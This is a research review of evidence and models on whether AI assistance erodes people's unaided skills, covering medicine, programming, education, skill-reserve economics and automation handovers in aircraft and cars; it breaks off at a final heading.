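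The largest recent study does not settle whether doctors lose unaided skill when they use AI. Calafiore (2026), in *AI lifts adenoma detection across all skill levels*, reports on more than 334,000 colonoscopies in the US Veterans Health Administration, which gave AI devices to 42 randomly selected facilities and compared them with 97 others. Adenoma detection rose from 50.7% to 54.9% at the facilities with devices and fell from 51.8% to 51.1% at the others. The 54.9% rate was measured with the devices available, and neither Calafiore nor AGA's *AI colonoscopy tool boosts adenoma detection in VA network, study finds* gives a rate for the same doctors with the devices switched off, so the figures are not enough to determine whether their unaided skill changed. Unlike the Polish, Japanese and Norwegian studies, this one included a large group of doctors at facilities without the devices over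 the same period. If both groups had regularly worked days without AI, comparing those days would have provided much better evidence of deskilling than anything now available.

### Learning with an AI at hand

The inexperienced Norwegian doctors had already done at least 100 colonoscopies. Someone who has AI from the first day might never learn to search without it (never-skilling), but might look competent as long as the AI works. An editorial on the Veterans study, which Calafiore quotes, raises this concern about trainees. Never-skilling is easier to study in an experiment than deskilling, because researchers can teach people a new skill instead of waiting years for them to lose an old one.

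Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, recruited 52 programmers who knew Python but had never used Trio, a Python library for writing programs that do several things at once. They had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio. Half could use an AI assistant that was able to write the full solution. Immediately afterwards, everyone took a quiz on Trio without AI. Anthropic, where Tamkin works, reports average scores of 50% for the group that had the assistant and 67% for the group that did not.

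The AI group was not significantly faster. Everyone in it finished, though, while 4 of the 26 people without AI ran out of time. The gap in quiz scores was largest on debugging, or finding out why code fails. People without AI had run into more errors during the tasks and had to fix them on their own, which is probably how they learned to debug. Debugging is also the skill a person most needs to oversee an AI programmer.

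Screen recordings showed that people used the assistant in very different ways.

| Use of the assistant | People | Average quiz score | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 39% | 19.5 min |
| Asked questions at first, then handed over the work | 4 | 35% | 22 min |
| Had it find and fix errors again and again | 4 | 24% | 31 min |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 65% | 22 min |
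| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 68% | 24 min |
| Had it write code, then asked about the code | 2 | 86% | 24 min |

The people who used the assistant to understand Trio did about as well as those without AI, or better. This doesn't prove that their way of using it made the difference, because they chose it themselves, and a curious programmer might have learned more under any conditions. The averages are also very rough, with only two to seven people in each row. Still, "using AI" seems too broad a description of what people did. Two people who pasted in the same generated code could learn very different amounts, depending on whether they asked how it worked.

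A classroom experiment by Bastani and colleagues (2025), the source of the earlier comparison of practice and exam results, tested the effect of the form of help more directly. It assigned whole classes of high-school mathematics students to ordinary practice, unrestricted help from GPT, or a version of GPT designed as a tutor. In Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues' reanalysis, unrestricted help raised practice scores by about 14 percentage points and the tutor by 36. In an exam minutes later, without AI, the unrestricted-help group scored about 5 points lower than the ordinary-practice group, while the tutor group scored about the same as the ordinary-practice group.

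The original analysis treated the 5-point loss as statistically significant. Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues found that it is not significant once the calculation properly accounts for the small number of classes. The data contain 2,848 student sessions, but students in the same class share a teacher and other influences, so the effective number of comparisons is closer to 44, the number of classes. The corrected interval runs from a loss of 12 points to a gain of 1.5. Unrestricted help may well have harmed learning, but the experiment can't establish that it did.

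A bigger series of randomised trials, reported in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, 2026), did detect harm. The 1,222 participants worked on tasks that included mathematical reasoning and reading comprehension. AI help improved performance while people had it, but when they then worked without it, they did significantly worse than people who had not had help and were more likely to give up. Liu proposes that people who get instant answers learn to expect them.

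A person who could solve a problem in ten minutes but gives up after three will fail a test of unaided performance, just like someone who lacks the skill. The reason for failing might matter when an operator's tool goes down. Someone responsible for an aircraft or a plant has much stronger reasons to persist than a volunteer in an experiment, so part of the effect might disappear in a real emergency, though nobody seems to have tested this.

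Other studies found neither harm nor lasting benefit. Shen and Tamkin cite work by Wiles and colleagues on consultants without technical training who did data science with AI. The consultants could do more with the AI but lost the extra ability when they no longer had it, so Wiles and colleagues compared the AI to an exoskeleton. Using the AI had not necessarily changed the consultants' own skills, but an organisation that counted them as data scientists would overestimate how many it had.

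### Learning the tool's errors

The clearest case of mis-skilling is the diagnostic experiment by Vicente and colleagues (2025), in which trainees repeated a biased AI's mistake when they later worked without it. Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues report that, in this later work, trainees who had used the AI made errors on 26% of the kind of case it had got wrong, compared with 1% for those who had trained alone. On other cases, the AI-trained group made almost no errors, compared with about 2% for the group that had trained alone.

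The error also spread to cases the trainees had never seen. When the evidence was evenly balanced between two answers, those who had trained with the AI chose the answer it would have favoured 76% of the time, compared with 39% for the others. A single shift in how much evidence they required before giving that answer would be enough to explain both the new mistakes and the slight improvement elsewhere.

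Mis-skilling is in some ways worse for an overseer than ordinary forgetting. A person who has forgotten how to judge a case may feel unsure and look for help, whereas a mis-skilled person has a definite opinion that agrees with the tool. A common precaution is to have reviewers judge a case before they see the software's recommendation, so that their opinion counts as separate evidence. But if they learned to judge from that software, the two opinions can share an error even when the reviewer has not seen the recommendation, which makes the reviewer's opinion less valuable as a check.

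Testing for mis-skilling requires cases that the tool is known to get wrong. A random sample of everyday work may contain so few of these that a reviewer who repeats all of the tool's errors still gets a high score. People who had already learned the tool's bias would keep it after switching to a better tool, though feedback on their own decisions would presumably correct it in time.

### When help carries over

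Some people become better at working alone after an AI has helped them. The skilled Japanese doctors may be an example. Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues also cite a study by Lira and colleagues (2025) in which people wrote better without AI after practising with it. In the experiment on misconceptions about psychology, a textbook explanation corrected fewer misconceptions than the AI at first, but its readers, like the AI's users, were still ahead of the comparison group after two months.

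Feedback seems to help, but the evidence is ambiguous. In Cabitza and Vicente's (2026) diagnostic study comparing forms of AI support, people who had received feedback after every case later got 56% of the cases that depended on an unstated criterion right when working alone, compared with 48% for those who had received only AI advice. On cases with known criteria, the feedback group scored 74% and the advice group 78%, and overall accuracy was almost identical. All the cases with the unstated criterion required the same answer, so the feedback may only have made people more likely to give that answer.

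The effect may also depend on the person. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) follows 10,419 users of Codeforces, a competitive programming website, from 2018 to 2025, and looks in their practice records for a pattern associated with AI use. A stronger pattern went with slower growth in skill among ordinary users, but not among those who appeared on the team lists of two major international contests. Among users who started in the AI era and reached the university contest, those who had moved furthest towards the pattern tended to do better when AI was prohibited.

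The results for elite programmers don't show that practicing with AI improved their skill, because programmers had to qualify for that group, and those whose skill had suffered from AI probably didn't. The paper also offers this interpretation, suggesting that some users let AI replace their practice, others use it to add to their practice, and a qualifying contest filters out most of the first kind. An employer that looks only at its successful staff may overestimate the benefit of its tools for the same reason.

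### Minutes, months and years

No study has yet measured how ten years of using an AI tool affects an operator's unaided skill. The experiments with random assignment are the best evidence that AI use caused a difference, but they tested people soon after a short session. Shen and Tamkin found that programmers who used an AI assistant for an hour learned less about Trio, a Python library, than those who worked without one. The experiment was too short to show whether programmers who kept using Trio at work would eventually learn it or keep letting the assistant do the work.

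*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes a similar gap in the data on AI at work. Controlled studies can measure whether people learn, but only on a small scale. AI providers have records of an enormous number of users, but these show what people do with AI, not what they could do without it. The paper argues that the available records would not reveal a large-scale loss of skill if one were happening, though it does not claim that one already is.

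Comparisons before and after an AI tool is introduced are closer to real work, but other changes over the same period can also affect the results. A longer study gives a skill more time to fade, but it also gives people more time to learn, change jobs or retire. If the worst performers leave, average performance may stay constant even as individuals get worse, so researchers need to follow the same people.

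Budzyń and colleagues call for randomised crossover trials, in which people work both with and without AI, in random order. This would control for the screening programme and other outside events, which would affect both orders. But crossover trials work best when the effect of the first period wears off before the second begins, and the fear is that deskilling doesn't wear off. Giving the tool to randomly chosen sites years before the others, and regularly testing everyone without it, would avoid this problem. It would also mean withholding a possibly useful tool from some patients for years, and switching it off now and then for the rest.

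## Models of how much skill survives and how much is needed

Nobody has followed operators for ten years, but a mathematical model can show what a set of assumptions would imply over that time. Krakauer's *Competitive and Complementary Tools* (2026) models how much unaided skill people keep while they work with a tool. Gan and Gan model how much checking skill an organisation will pay to keep, and how much it needs when its automated checker fails.

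### Competence and reliance

Krakauer follows two quantities, each between 0 and 1. *Competence*, written ι (iota), is how well the user would do the task without the tool. *Reliance*, x, is the share of the steps that the user leaves to the tool. They change at these rates:

dι/dt = r(1 − x)(τ − ι) − μxι

dx/dt = βaσ(ι_c − ι)(1 − x) − (α(1 − a) + ε)x

| Symbol | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| a | Availability of the tool, from 0 (never) to 1 (always) | Varies |
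| r | Speed of learning from steps the user does | 1.0 |
| μ | Speed of forgetting through steps left to the tool | 1.2 |
| τ | Highest competence the user can build with this tool | 1.0 |
| ι_c | Competence below which leaving steps to the tool becomes tempting | 0.5 |
| σ | S-shaped curve from 0 to 1 that represents the temptation | Steepness k = 12 |
| β | How strongly availability and temptation increase reliance | 3.0 |
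| α | How fast reliance fades when the tool is unavailable | 1.0 |
| ε | How fast reliance fades in any case | 0.1 |

A plant operator, for example, can either estimate a tank's future level or accept a predictive model's figure. The operator learns from every estimate, and learns fastest when their competence is far below its ceiling τ. Accepting the model's figures reduces the operator's competence. Reliance grows when the model is available and the operator's competence is low, and shrinks when the model is often unavailable.

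The temptation σ falls steeply as competence rises past 0.5. It is 0.92 at a competence of 0.3 and 0.08 at 0.7, so a moderate loss of skill in this range makes an operator far more inclined to accept the model's figures.

### Why two stable states appear

Suppose the tool's availability is 0.6. Once reliance has settled, an operator with a competence of 0.7 leaves about 23% of the steps to the tool. They learn slightly faster than they forget, so their competence rises. An operator with a competence of 0.6 leaves about 45% of the steps to the tool and forgets faster than they learn. Their competence falls, which makes the tool more tempting and reduces their practice further.

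Operators who start above a skill level of 0.67 rise to 0.99 and leave about 1% of the steps to the tool, while those who start below it fall to 0.19 and leave 78%. Two people with the same tool and nearly the same initial skill can therefore end up with very different skill levels.

If the plant gradually makes the tool more available, a trained operator's competence stays high for a long time and is still about 0.93 at an availability of 0.86. At an availability of about 0.87, the skilled state disappears and competence falls to about 0.07. A test of unaided performance shortly before the fall would have shown little wrong.

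When availability returns to 0.6, competence recovers only to 0.19, because the operator is now unskilled, still finds the tool tempting and gets too little practice. Availability has to fall below about 0.38 before the operator does enough of the work to return to the skilled state. This dependence on the past is called *hysteresis*.

In the model, a beginner with no competence becomes dependent on any tool with an availability above about 0.38, while a well-trained person can avoid dependence at availabilities up to 0.87. Krakauer therefore recommends teaching arithmetic before calculators and programming before coding agents, and predicts that any group taught in the reverse order will lose the skill.

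Classroom research on calculators gives some reason to doubt that an easily available tool will generally weaken the skill it replaces. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* cites meta-analyses of 79 and 54 studies in which calculators improved pupils' operational and problem-solving skills. Many of those pupils had presumably learned some arithmetic first, so the studies do not directly test whether the order of teaching matters.

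### Maps, satellite navigation and transparency

In this model, the ceiling τ is a property of the tool. Krakauer calls it *transparency*, the share of the tool's workings that a user can reconstruct mentally. A map shows how places lie in relation to one another, so people who have used it for a while can often find their way without it. Satellite navigation gives the next turn without showing how it was calculated.

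Nobody has measured the transparency (τ) of these tools, which limits how much a user can learn from them, but Krakauer estimates it at 0.93 for the map and 0.25 for satellite navigation. With these values and an availability of 0.6, a practised map user in the model ends up with a competence of about 0.90 and a satellite navigation user with about 0.05. If τ is below 0.5, even users who have learned all they can from the tool are tempted to leave the work to it. At the moderate availability Krakauer examined, these users lose their competence however skilled they were.

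How people use a language model affects whether they can later work without it. Users who reconstruct and check an answer learn a method small enough to remember. Users who simply accept answers would have to learn the whole model to do without it, and the model is far too large for that.

Krakauer cites a study in which people guided by satellite navigation learned less about their routes than map readers did. In another, heavier users of satellite navigation lost more spatial memory over three years, although they had not started with a poorer sense of direction. Both findings fit the idea of transparency, but they also fit the simpler explanation that map readers get more practice at navigating because they have to work out the route, even if both groups travel along the same streets.

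The claim about experts is weaker. The simulation starts every user at or below the tool's ceiling, so a taxi driver with a competence of 0.9 would drop to 0.25 when they switched on satellite navigation. If the driver instead started at 0.9, τ − ι would be negative, and finding the way unaided would lower the driver's competence. For a real operator, the ceiling should reflect everything they can learn from, including the process itself, other instruments and a simulator.

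### How strong the evidence is

Krakauer grades the published support for each part of the model. The evidence that unused skills decay and that reliance leads to more reliance is rated "strong". The evidence that performance with a tool can stay high while unaided competence falls is moderate and covers only short periods. Support for the claim about two stable states is rated "moderate; indirect" and comes from aviation, where pilots who rarely fly by hand lose confidence, so they prefer the autopilot and get even less practice.

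A vicious circle does not always produce two stable states. If k is 6 instead of 12 and every other value stays the same, temptation grows more gradually as skill fades, and the equations have only one stable state at each level of availability. Competence then falls gradually as the tool becomes more available and recovers along the same path as it becomes less available. The tipping points depend on how abruptly people start to rely on a tool, and Krakauer has no measurement of this.

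They also depend on operators choosing freely how much to rely on the tool. If an employer made operators do 80% of the steps themselves, their competence would settle at about 0.77 regardless of the tool's availability, and there would be no second state to fall into.

In other models, how well a lost skill recovers depends on what is assumed about learning. *The enrichment paradox* (Park, Kim and Han, 2026) assumes that people need some remaining skill to learn, so someone who has lost nearly all of it recovers extremely slowly, even if the tool disappears. In Krakauer's equations, by contrast, people learn fastest when their competence is lowest, so taking the tool away completely always restores the skill.

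Park and colleagues also find a threshold, at about 0.85, but its closeness to 0.87 is a coincidence. Their threshold concerns the AI's ability relative to people's, not how often the tool is available. They estimated the speed of forgetting in each of four fields from a single result. In aviation, they treated a test that 38% of pilots failed as a 38% loss of ability, which is a very rough conversion.

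Frigerio, Caruso and colleagues (2026) show in *Modeling the Coevolution of Human Skills and AI Adoption* that forgetting may not be enough to trap a whole population either. In their model, people copy others who do well, and AI-assisted work loses value as more people produce similar work. Two stable states appear only if the loss of skill outweighs this loss of originality. In one example, tracking individual skills instead of the population average narrowed the range of AI benefits that allowed two states from 0.33–0.92 to 0.79–0.96.

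Krakauer proposes a direct test in which researchers raise a tool's availability until people lose the skill, then lower it to see at what level of availability the skill returns. The Norwegian colonoscopy study came fairly close to this test, but it detected no loss of skill, so it could not show whether a loss would have persisted.

### How much skill an organisation chooses to keep

Gan and Gan model an organisation whose reviewers look for errors with the help of an automated checker. The reviewers lose 15% of their trained skill each period unless the organisation replaces it. It can do so by training them or by letting them do some routine reviews by hand, which is slower than using the checker. The checker is unavailable a fifth of the time, and each outage lasts about eight periods on average. The organisation tries to minimise the combined cost of maintaining skill and missing errors.

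The model measures skill in units of d'², so that it adds to the evidence from the checker. The benefit of one more unit depends on how much evidence the reviewers already have. With a false-alarm rate of 5%, adding one unit to reviewers who have no special training changes detection as follows:

| Checker | Detection before | Detection after |
|---|---|---|
| Weakest checker, working | 47% | 59% |
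| Strongest checker, working | 99.1% | 99.4% |
| No checker | 13% | 30% |

While the strongest checker is working, it leaves so few errors that extra operator skill hardly matters. That skill would still be valuable when the checker fails, but failures are less common than normal operation. An organisation that compares costs and benefits will therefore pay for less skill after it gets a better checker.

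This reasoning requires each further piece of evidence to add less than the one before. In Gan and Gan's model, that is always true if the false-alarm rate is above 2.28%, the share of a bell curve more than two standard deviations above its mean. Under a stricter limit on false alarms, weak evidence is rarely enough to raise an alarm. Extra evidence can then become more useful as it accumulates, and a better checker may increase the value of human skill. But this happens only when detection is below 50%, so if the working checker can find at least half of the errors with only untrained reviewers, a better one still reduces the value of skill.

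People must also contribute evidence while the checker works. *Managing the Human Fallback* (Singh, Ghosh and Dai, 2026) instead assumes that fallback skill matters only when the AI fails. In its model, how often people have to step in depends on how reliable the AI is, not on how capable it is.

Gan and Gan simulated organisations with three different checkers. In each case, the checker had worked for a long time before it failed.

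| Checker | Routine practice kept | Trained skill (d'²) | Detection with checker working | Detection when it first fails | Detection ten periods later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weakest | 100% | 5.12 | 86.8% | 75.0% | 77.8% |
| Middle | 31% | 2.46 | 91.1% | 50.0% | 74.6% |
| Strongest | 0% | 0.48 | 99.3% | 21.5% | 71.5% |

With the strongest checker, the organisation misses fewer than one error in a hundred during normal work, but nearly four in five when the checker first fails. It has given up routine practice and relies on a little training, because the first units of skill cost less to produce through training than through practice. After the checker fails, the organisation starts to rebuild skill and closes most of the gap within ten periods.

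Gan and Gan simulated all of these percentages, using costs, a rate of skill loss and a pattern of failures chosen for illustration. Different values could make the gap much smaller, especially if training were cheap. The direction of the effect is more secure. They prove that if a better checker makes extra human skill less useful, it never increases the amount of new skill the organisation pays for in a single decision about next period's skill.

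In these simulations, the organisation foresees the loss of skill and bears the full harm from missed errors, yet it still lets its reserve shrink. If it bore only 30% of the harm, it would keep even less, and with the middle checker its detection rate at the start of a failure would be 23% instead of 50%.

### The reserve rule

An organisation may decide that its reviewers must always be able to find a certain share of errors without the checker. This sets a required level of skill, R. The *skill reserve* when the checker fails must be larger than R, because skill keeps fading until new training takes effect.

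Let q be the share of skill that survives from one period to the next. If the organisation starts with a reserve K, it has qK after one period, q²K after two, and so on. New training takes L periods to have any effect, so existing skill has to cover the decision at the moment of failure and the next L − 1 decisions. At the last of these, q^(L−1) × K remains, and this must be at least R. Therefore:

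K ≥ R / q^(L−1)

Suppose the required skill is 1, reviewers lose 10% per period and training takes four periods. The reserve must then start at 1/0.9³ = 1.372 or higher. From 1.372 it falls to 1.235, then 1.111, and reaches 1.000 just before the new training begins to help. An organisation that started with exactly 1 would have fallen to 0.729 by then.

Slower training requires a larger reserve. With a lag of eight periods instead of four, the reserve would have to be 2.09. Trainees who are about to qualify reduce the reserve needed. If they add 0.2 units of skill one period after the failure, a starting reserve of 1.15 is enough. A promise to begin training after the failure does not reduce the reserve needed.

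The rule assumes that reviewers learn nothing useful from working without the checker during those first periods. Krakauer's equations imply the opposite, since people without a tool do every step themselves and so regain competence. Gan and Gan accept that the required reserve is smaller if the work itself maintains skill. Whether it does probably depends on reviewers soon learning which errors they missed.

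### A minimum standard or the lowest expected cost

An organisation that minimises expected cost weighs each kind of failure by its probability. If interruptions become half as likely, their expected harm also halves, and a large reserve of skill becomes less worthwhile. A minimum standard doesn't depend on how likely failures are. If reviewers must find at least 50% of errors whenever the checker is down, they need the same skill whether it fails once a month or once in ten years.

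In Gan and Gan's simulation, this standard adds no cost with the weakest and middle checkers, because an organisation that minimises cost already keeps enough skill to meet it. With the strongest checker, the standard adds about 15% to the cost per period. An organisation with a better checker would choose to keep less skill, so a fixed standard adds more to its costs.

To minimise expected cost, an organisation must estimate how often the checker will fail and for how long, but organisations rarely see enough failures to do this well. Average downtime is not enough, because two checkers may both be down 20% of the time, one in many short interruptions and the other in a few long ones. The organisation has more reason to rebuild skill during a long interruption, when there is more time to use it.

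The estimate is also wrong if errors are more common when the checker fails. For example, a large software update might both disable the checker and introduce new errors. An organisation that assumed a constant error rate would then keep too small a reserve. The 50% standard would still hold for each error, but more errors would get through in total.

Reviewers can also meet a standard without keeping more skill if they become more suspicious during an interruption. If the organisation with the strongest checker accepts a false-alarm rate of 20% instead of 5%, it detects 50.6% of errors at the start of a failure instead of 21.5%, with no additional training. Its staff then have to re-examine or hold back one in five sound changes, so this works only if the delay is harmless.

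### More than one kind of skill

Both models represent skill by a single number, which is a serious simplification. The airline pilots in Casner's experiment, for example, were better at handling the controls than at diagnosing faults. A crew that could not diagnose a fault might still have an acceptable average across the two abilities.

Gan and Gan suggest treating each skill as a separate task with its own requirement, survival rate and training lag. Suppose a crew keeps 95% of its handling skill and 80% of its diagnostic skill from one period to the next. With a lag of four periods, it would have to hold 1.17 times the required handling skill and 1.95 times the required diagnostic skill. Using the average survival rate for both skills would leave too small a reserve for diagnosis. The model covers only detection, so an organisation that met the standard might still respond too slowly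 or make the wrong correction.

*A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (Jolakoski, Trajanov and colleagues, 2026) uses two quantities, reasoning in new situations and knowledge gained from experience. AI can affect each differently, and they affect each other. This is more realistic in one respect, but both are broad mental abilities rather than the skills of a particular job. The authors describe irreversible decline caused by AI as a modelling hypothesis, not an established finding.

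It also matters who has the skill. Lambiotte (2026), in *Skill erosion, individual memory and the reversibility of AI adoption*, simulated populations that started with the same average skill and 70% of people using AI. Some ended with everyone using AI and others with nobody using it. Skill held by people who still worked unaided had about three times as much influence on the outcome as skill held by AI users, whose skill was fading. A department's average test score could likewise hide that its best diagnosticians no longer do any diagnosis.

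### When the better tool is still the right choice

Accepting the loss of a skill can be reasonable when a tool does the job better. In *The Augmentation Trap*, Caosun and Aral (2026) work out when this is so for a manager who foresees the loss. They measure output so that a fully skilled worker without AI produces 1. In one of their examples, the AI is equally useful to novices and experts. If its benefit, measured on the same scale, is between 0.75 and 1.25, the manager adopts it for the early gains, although output eventually falls below 1. With a benefit of 1.0, output first rises by about 11% and later settles about 2% below where it started. Above 1.25, the worker loses skill but still produces more in the long run, at least until the AI is so useful that it takes over the whole job.

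Aouad, Lykouris and Zhong (2026), in *Human-AI Productivity Paradoxes*, show that improving an AI's output can reduce average productivity if the AI still fails as often as before. People put in less effort because the AI usually does more of the work, so they have done less of it themselves when the AI fails.

In Gan and Gan's simulation, the strongest checker remains the best choice on average, even counting the failures. Over a long period, the organisation with it misses 8.8% of errors, compared with 15.0% for the one with the weakest checker. During interruptions, however, the organisation with the strongest checker misses more errors (41.3%) than the one with the weakest (23.0%).

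The 50% standard doesn't make the weaker checker preferable either. When both organisations start with the same skill, the strongest checker costs 0.701 per period, or 0.807 with the standard, while the weakest costs 1.835. On these invented figures, the organisation should buy the better checker and spend some of the savings on keeping its reviewers in practice. If it can safely stop work until the checker is repaired, it may need hardly any reserve.

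## Handing control to the operator

A reserve of skill helps only if the operator can use it in time. In Gan and Gan's model, the operator switches instantly to unaided work when a checker fails. But an aircraft, car or plant keeps running while the operator works out what has happened, and the fault that shut off the automation may also have damaged the operator's instruments.

### From the trigger to stable control

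Suppose an airliner is cruising on autopilot while fuel leaks slowly from its left wing. As that wing gets lighter, the aircraft tends to roll to the right. The autopilot counters this by moving the ailerons, the hinged surfaces that bank the aircraft, a little further every few minutes. This keeps the wings level, so the pilots don't feel the imbalance.

The autopilot hands over control when it reaches the largest correction it can make. By then, fuel has been leaking for an hour, and the autopilot has hidden the leak by keeping the wings level. The pilots could have caught it earlier by comparing the fuel gauges or, if the cockpit had a display for it, by checking the size of the autopilot's correction.

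The *alert* comes next. Pilots can tell from a horn that the autopilot has disconnected but not why, since the same horn would sound for a computer fault. Some handovers have no alert because the automation has not detected the hazard.

During *reorientation*, the pilots drop what they were doing and rebuild their situation awareness. They need to see the aircraft's current nose angle, bank, speed and altitude, which the instruments show, but they also need to know that the autopilot was holding a large correction to the left a second ago. Without that correction, the aircraft rolls right, apparently for no reason.

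*Diagnosis* means finding the cause. A roll to the right looks much the same whether it comes from turbulence, a jammed aileron or missing fuel. The operator can tell these causes apart by checking the fuel gauges or a record of the autopilot's corrections, since turbulence wouldn't make those corrections grow steadily for an hour.

Pilots often have to act before they know what is wrong with the aircraft, as the fire lieutenant did when he ordered his crew out of the house. Their first action should therefore be safe under almost any explanation, such as gently levelling the wings. They may still push the controls too hard or too gently, because they haven't felt how the aircraft handles since it became lopsided.

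The pilots reach *stable control* when they can hold the intended path and know what they will have to do next. Leveling the wings is not enough because the leak continues. A correction that works now will be too small in ten minutes, and pilots who blamed a gust will be surprised again.

### What a handover message should contain

A good handover message in this example would give the pilots four pieces of information that the automation has and that would save them a lot of work.

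| Part of the message | Fuel-leak example |
|---|---|
| State of the system | Wings level at 35,000 feet; left wing two tonnes lighter than the right |
| Recent actions | Correction to the left, growing for an hour |
| Reason for the transfer | The correction has reached its limit; the computers are working |
| Tools that can still be trusted | Flight displays agree with one another; the growing correction supports the fuel gauges |

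The autopilot's recent actions are probably the most valuable part, because the pilots can't learn them from the instruments. They also provide evidence independent of the fuel gauge. If the gauge were wrong and the tank were full, the autopilot would not have needed a growing correction.

The list is inferred from accidents and would need testing in a simulator. Nobody can read four lines while an aircraft is rolling, so the system could give the reason in a few words at the moment of transfer and keep the rest on a display. Better still, it could report the growing correction half an hour earlier, when the pilots had time to think, though no message can convey how a lopsided aircraft feels to fly.

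Reporting which tools can be trusted is the hardest part of the handover message to automate. A system that hasn't detected a sensor fault will list the sensor as working, so this part of the message has to be based on independent evidence.

### How long drivers take to respond

Researchers have timed handovers most thoroughly in driving. *Takeover time* runs from the request to take over until the driver first acts on the controls. The *time budget* runs from the request until it is too late to avoid harm. Researchers usually measure the budget to the moment the car would reach the obstacle, which slightly overstates it because the car needs time to slow down or change lanes.

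*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) compiled 520 average takeover times from 129 studies, nearly all done in simulators. The mean was 2.72 seconds, and the averages ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, according to *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026), a systematic review of 100 articles.

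Much of this range reflects differences in what the experiments required of drivers. Drivers who had to brake for a large red stop sign took 0.87 seconds on average. The average of nearly 20 seconds came from an experiment that gave drivers a 60-second countdown, so they had little reason to hurry. A long takeover time can mean either that a driver could not respond sooner or that they saw no need to.

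Zhang and colleagues compared conditions within studies, looked for correlations across studies, and combined both approaches in a statistical model. All three methods led to the same conclusions. Drivers took over sooner when the situation was urgent, when they were not holding a device or doing a visual task, and when the request came as a sound or vibration. They were also faster if they had already taken over earlier in the same experiment. Age had no consistent effect.

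The effect of earlier takeovers is a reason to treat the simulator averages as optimistic, since somebody whose car has driven itself without trouble for two years has had no such practice. Four vehicle manufacturers reported 1,143 takeovers with short average times, between 0.83 and 3.10 seconds, but many of those drivers were presumably test drivers watching for trouble.

Averages also hide the slowest drivers, who are the most likely to crash. *Transition from automated to manual driving* (Martens and Zhang, 2020), a presentation of the meta-analysis, notes that individual drivers could have taken much longer than the study means. Conditions that raised the mean also increased the spread. In one experiment without urgency, individual times ranged from 1.9 to 25.7 seconds.

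### How much time to give them

The most common time budget in experiments is seven seconds. Recommendations in the studies reviewed by Liang and colleagues range from 5 to 15 seconds, partly because the studies tested different situations and partly because they defined success differently. A driver may need a different budget at 80 km/h than at 130 km/h.

The review divides the time budget into the takeover time and a *buffer*, the time left after the driver's first deliberate input. Across the studies that allowed a comparison, the average takeover time was 2.65 seconds, and the recommended budgets left a buffer of 6.00 seconds. So drivers would spend less than a third of the budget getting to the controls and would need the rest to deal with the hazard.

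Giving the driver more time to take over does not always help. If the request comes very early, the driver may see nothing wrong, assume it is a false alarm and go back to watching a film. Liang and colleagues therefore hypothesize that results improve as the time budget grows and then slowly decline, which future experiments would need to quantify.

An adaptive time budget would give each driver the predicted takeover time plus a suitable buffer. In *Adaptive Time Budgets for Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transition* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025), 57 people each took over nine times in a simulator and steered around a crash on a motorway. They had seven seconds each time, but the traffic and the difficulty of a memory task varied. Nobody crashed, but denser traffic led to harder braking, sharper steering and lower satisfaction. Drivers did best when they had a buffer of five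 to six seconds left after taking over.

This result is weaker support for longer budgets than it first appears. The budget was always seven seconds, so drivers with a buffer of five to six seconds were those who had responded within one or two. The experiment therefore shows that fast responders did well, but not that slow responders would have done as well with more time. Most drivers did say they wanted a longer budget. Those who took two seconds to respond preferred about 7.9 seconds, and those who took five preferred about 10.4.

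Liang and colleagues use these preferences to derive a rule that adds 6.35 seconds to a predicted takeover time of up to three seconds and 5.30 seconds to a longer one. The rule matched drivers' preferences better than a fixed seven seconds, with a 13% lower average error, but nobody drove with it. The total time also drops oddly when the prediction passes three seconds, so a driver with a predicted time of 3.0 seconds would get 9.35 seconds, while a slightly slower one at 3.1 would get only 8.4.

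A car can adapt the budget only if it can predict that it will need help, as it might when its map shows roadworks. If a sensor fails without warning, the car can't send the request any earlier. The budget then depends on how long the car can stay safe without that sensor, for example by slowing down in its lane.

### Why a fast first action can be a poor takeover

The driver with the shorter takeover time can still be the one who crashes. For example, two drivers are each 40 metres behind a slower car and closing at 10 metres per second. The first starts braking after one second, with 30 metres left, but reduces the closing speed by only 1.5 metres per second every second. At that rate the car needs 33 metres to stop closing, so it hits the one in front. The second driver starts braking after two seconds, with 20 metres left, but reduces the closing speed by 5 metres per second every second.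 This car needs only 10 metres to stop closing, so it avoids the crash with 10 metres to spare.

Short takeover times can also result from an emergency. In the studies that Liang and colleagues reviewed, people who had little time to take over responded quickly but then drove poorly because they overreacted. Takeover time and the quality of control also depend on partly different factors. *Simulating automated vehicle take-overs*, a review of driving experiments, found that silent failures and handheld tasks affected both, while trust, fatigue and alcohol mainly affected how people drove afterwards.

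The best recent evidence from real roads is *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (Wang and Zhou, 2026). Wang and Zhou recorded 16,446 takeovers by 364 drivers of partially automated cars, and analysed 6,206 in which the driver was staying in lane or following another car. Most experiments measure a driver's response from the moment of a takeover request, but many of these drivers took over without being asked. In 65.6% of the takeovers that involved braking or steering, the driver began to brake or steer before the automation disengaged, though typically by less than a tenth of a second.

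Taking control did not end the danger at once. Wang and Zhou measured the time to collision, the gap to the car ahead divided by the closing speed. In 2,031 cases, the car was still closing on the one ahead when the automation disengaged. In 78.5% of these, the time to collision fell lower in the five seconds after disengagement than it had in the five seconds before. Where drivers braked, the average time to collision reached its lowest point about 1.2 seconds after disengagement. They estimate that about three-quarters of the conflicts were resolved within five seconds.

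These figures don't show that the drivers performed badly. People tend to take over because a situation is getting worse, and even perfect braking takes time to work. In the example above, the time to collision would keep falling at first even if the first driver braked just hard enough to avoid a crash. Most of the recorded cases were also mild, with the typical lowest time to collision falling from 12.8 seconds before the takeover to 8.7 seconds after. The study didn't compare these drivers with drivers who had been in control all along, so it can't show how much of the decline came from the handover.

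Wang and Zhou reviewed 749 safety-critical takeovers, 323 of which involved rapidly closing on a vehicle ahead. In 97 of those 323, a vehicle plainly visible in the video was missing from the car's recorded signals, appeared late or did not match them. The recordings don't show which component was at fault, but a collision warning that used the same signals might also have failed to sound, leaving the driver to rely on sight alone.

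### Does more automation make its failure worse?

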